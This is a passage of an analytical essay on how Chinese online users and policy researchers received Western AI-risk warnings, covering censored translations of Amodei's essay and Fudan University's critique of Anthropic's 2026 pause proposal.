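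Zhihu had the busiest discussions in the collection. Threads on "AI 2027" reached nearly 200,000 views, and those on Amodei's essay nearly 280,000. Duff quotes one Zhihu user who took the danger seriously and compared humanity to passengers in the back of a car, debating where to eat while the front is already over the cliff. One quotation cannot show how common that view was, and view counts measure how often people opened a page, not whether they agreed with it.

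These findings are weak evidence of how Zhihu users reacted in 2023. Most of the sources were articles that summarised an essay for the public, and a writer can do that neutrally even when the readers commenting on the article are hostile. China's position had also changed since 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its models in early 2025, and readers who no longer think China is far behind have less reason to see a warning as an attempt to keep it there. The pause letter also asked laboratories to stop work, whereas a forecast such as "AI 2027" can interest people who would reject any such demand.

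Self-censorship may have made the coverage look calmer than its writers were. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial site, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that named the Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made these changes without instructions from the state, since the original essays were freely available in China. He adds that their readers may simply have been more interested in technology than geopolitics.

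Readers who never saw the hostile passages cut from the essays had less reason to suspect the essayists' motives, so the friendly reception was partly a response to edited texts. Users who avoided the whole subject of US–China relations would also have kept any suspicions to themselves. But censorship is unlikely to explain all of the silence, because criticism of the United States is common both in the official press and on Zhihu. Accusing Americans of bad faith would have been less risky than repeating Amodei's criticism of the Party.

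### Anthropic's call for a pause in 2026

Chinese policy researchers openly made both charges when an American company itself called for a pause. In a report published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. It proposed that leading laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together, provided each could verify what the others were doing.

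Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by Yao Xu and four colleagues, noted that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing three days earlier. The figures that showed the danger also showed investors Anthropic's technical lead. Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter, when Anthropic was much smaller, and the Fudan researchers reported that some commentators thought his change of position was no coincidence. They also described the company's close work with American intelligence agencies and argued that its limits on military use mainly protected people in the United States. They warned that calls for a pause could become tools of competition between states.

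The timing gives some reason for suspicion, but it does not show that Anthropic was insincere. Amodei may have changed his mind because the systems had changed, and a verified pause would have bound his company too. The Fudan researchers' stronger point is that Anthropic did not clearly commit to slowing its own work, and released two new models five days after the report.

Much of their argument about commercial motives came from Americans. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of seeking government protection from cheaper open-source competitors, and Altman called its approach "fear-based marketing". Altman himself had signed the extinction statement three years earlier and faced much the same accusation. Suspicion of commercial motives is therefore not evidence of a particularly Chinese distrust, and a Zhihu user who voiced it in 2023 could have taken it from the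 American press.

The geopolitical charge gained some support eight days after Anthropic's report, when the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to bar non-US nationals from its two new models. Anthropic withdrew the models from all customers. But the order came from an administration that had not backed the pause, so it is evidence of American policy, not of Anthropic's motives. The Fudan University article records the views of policy specialists and does not cover how Zhihu users reacted.
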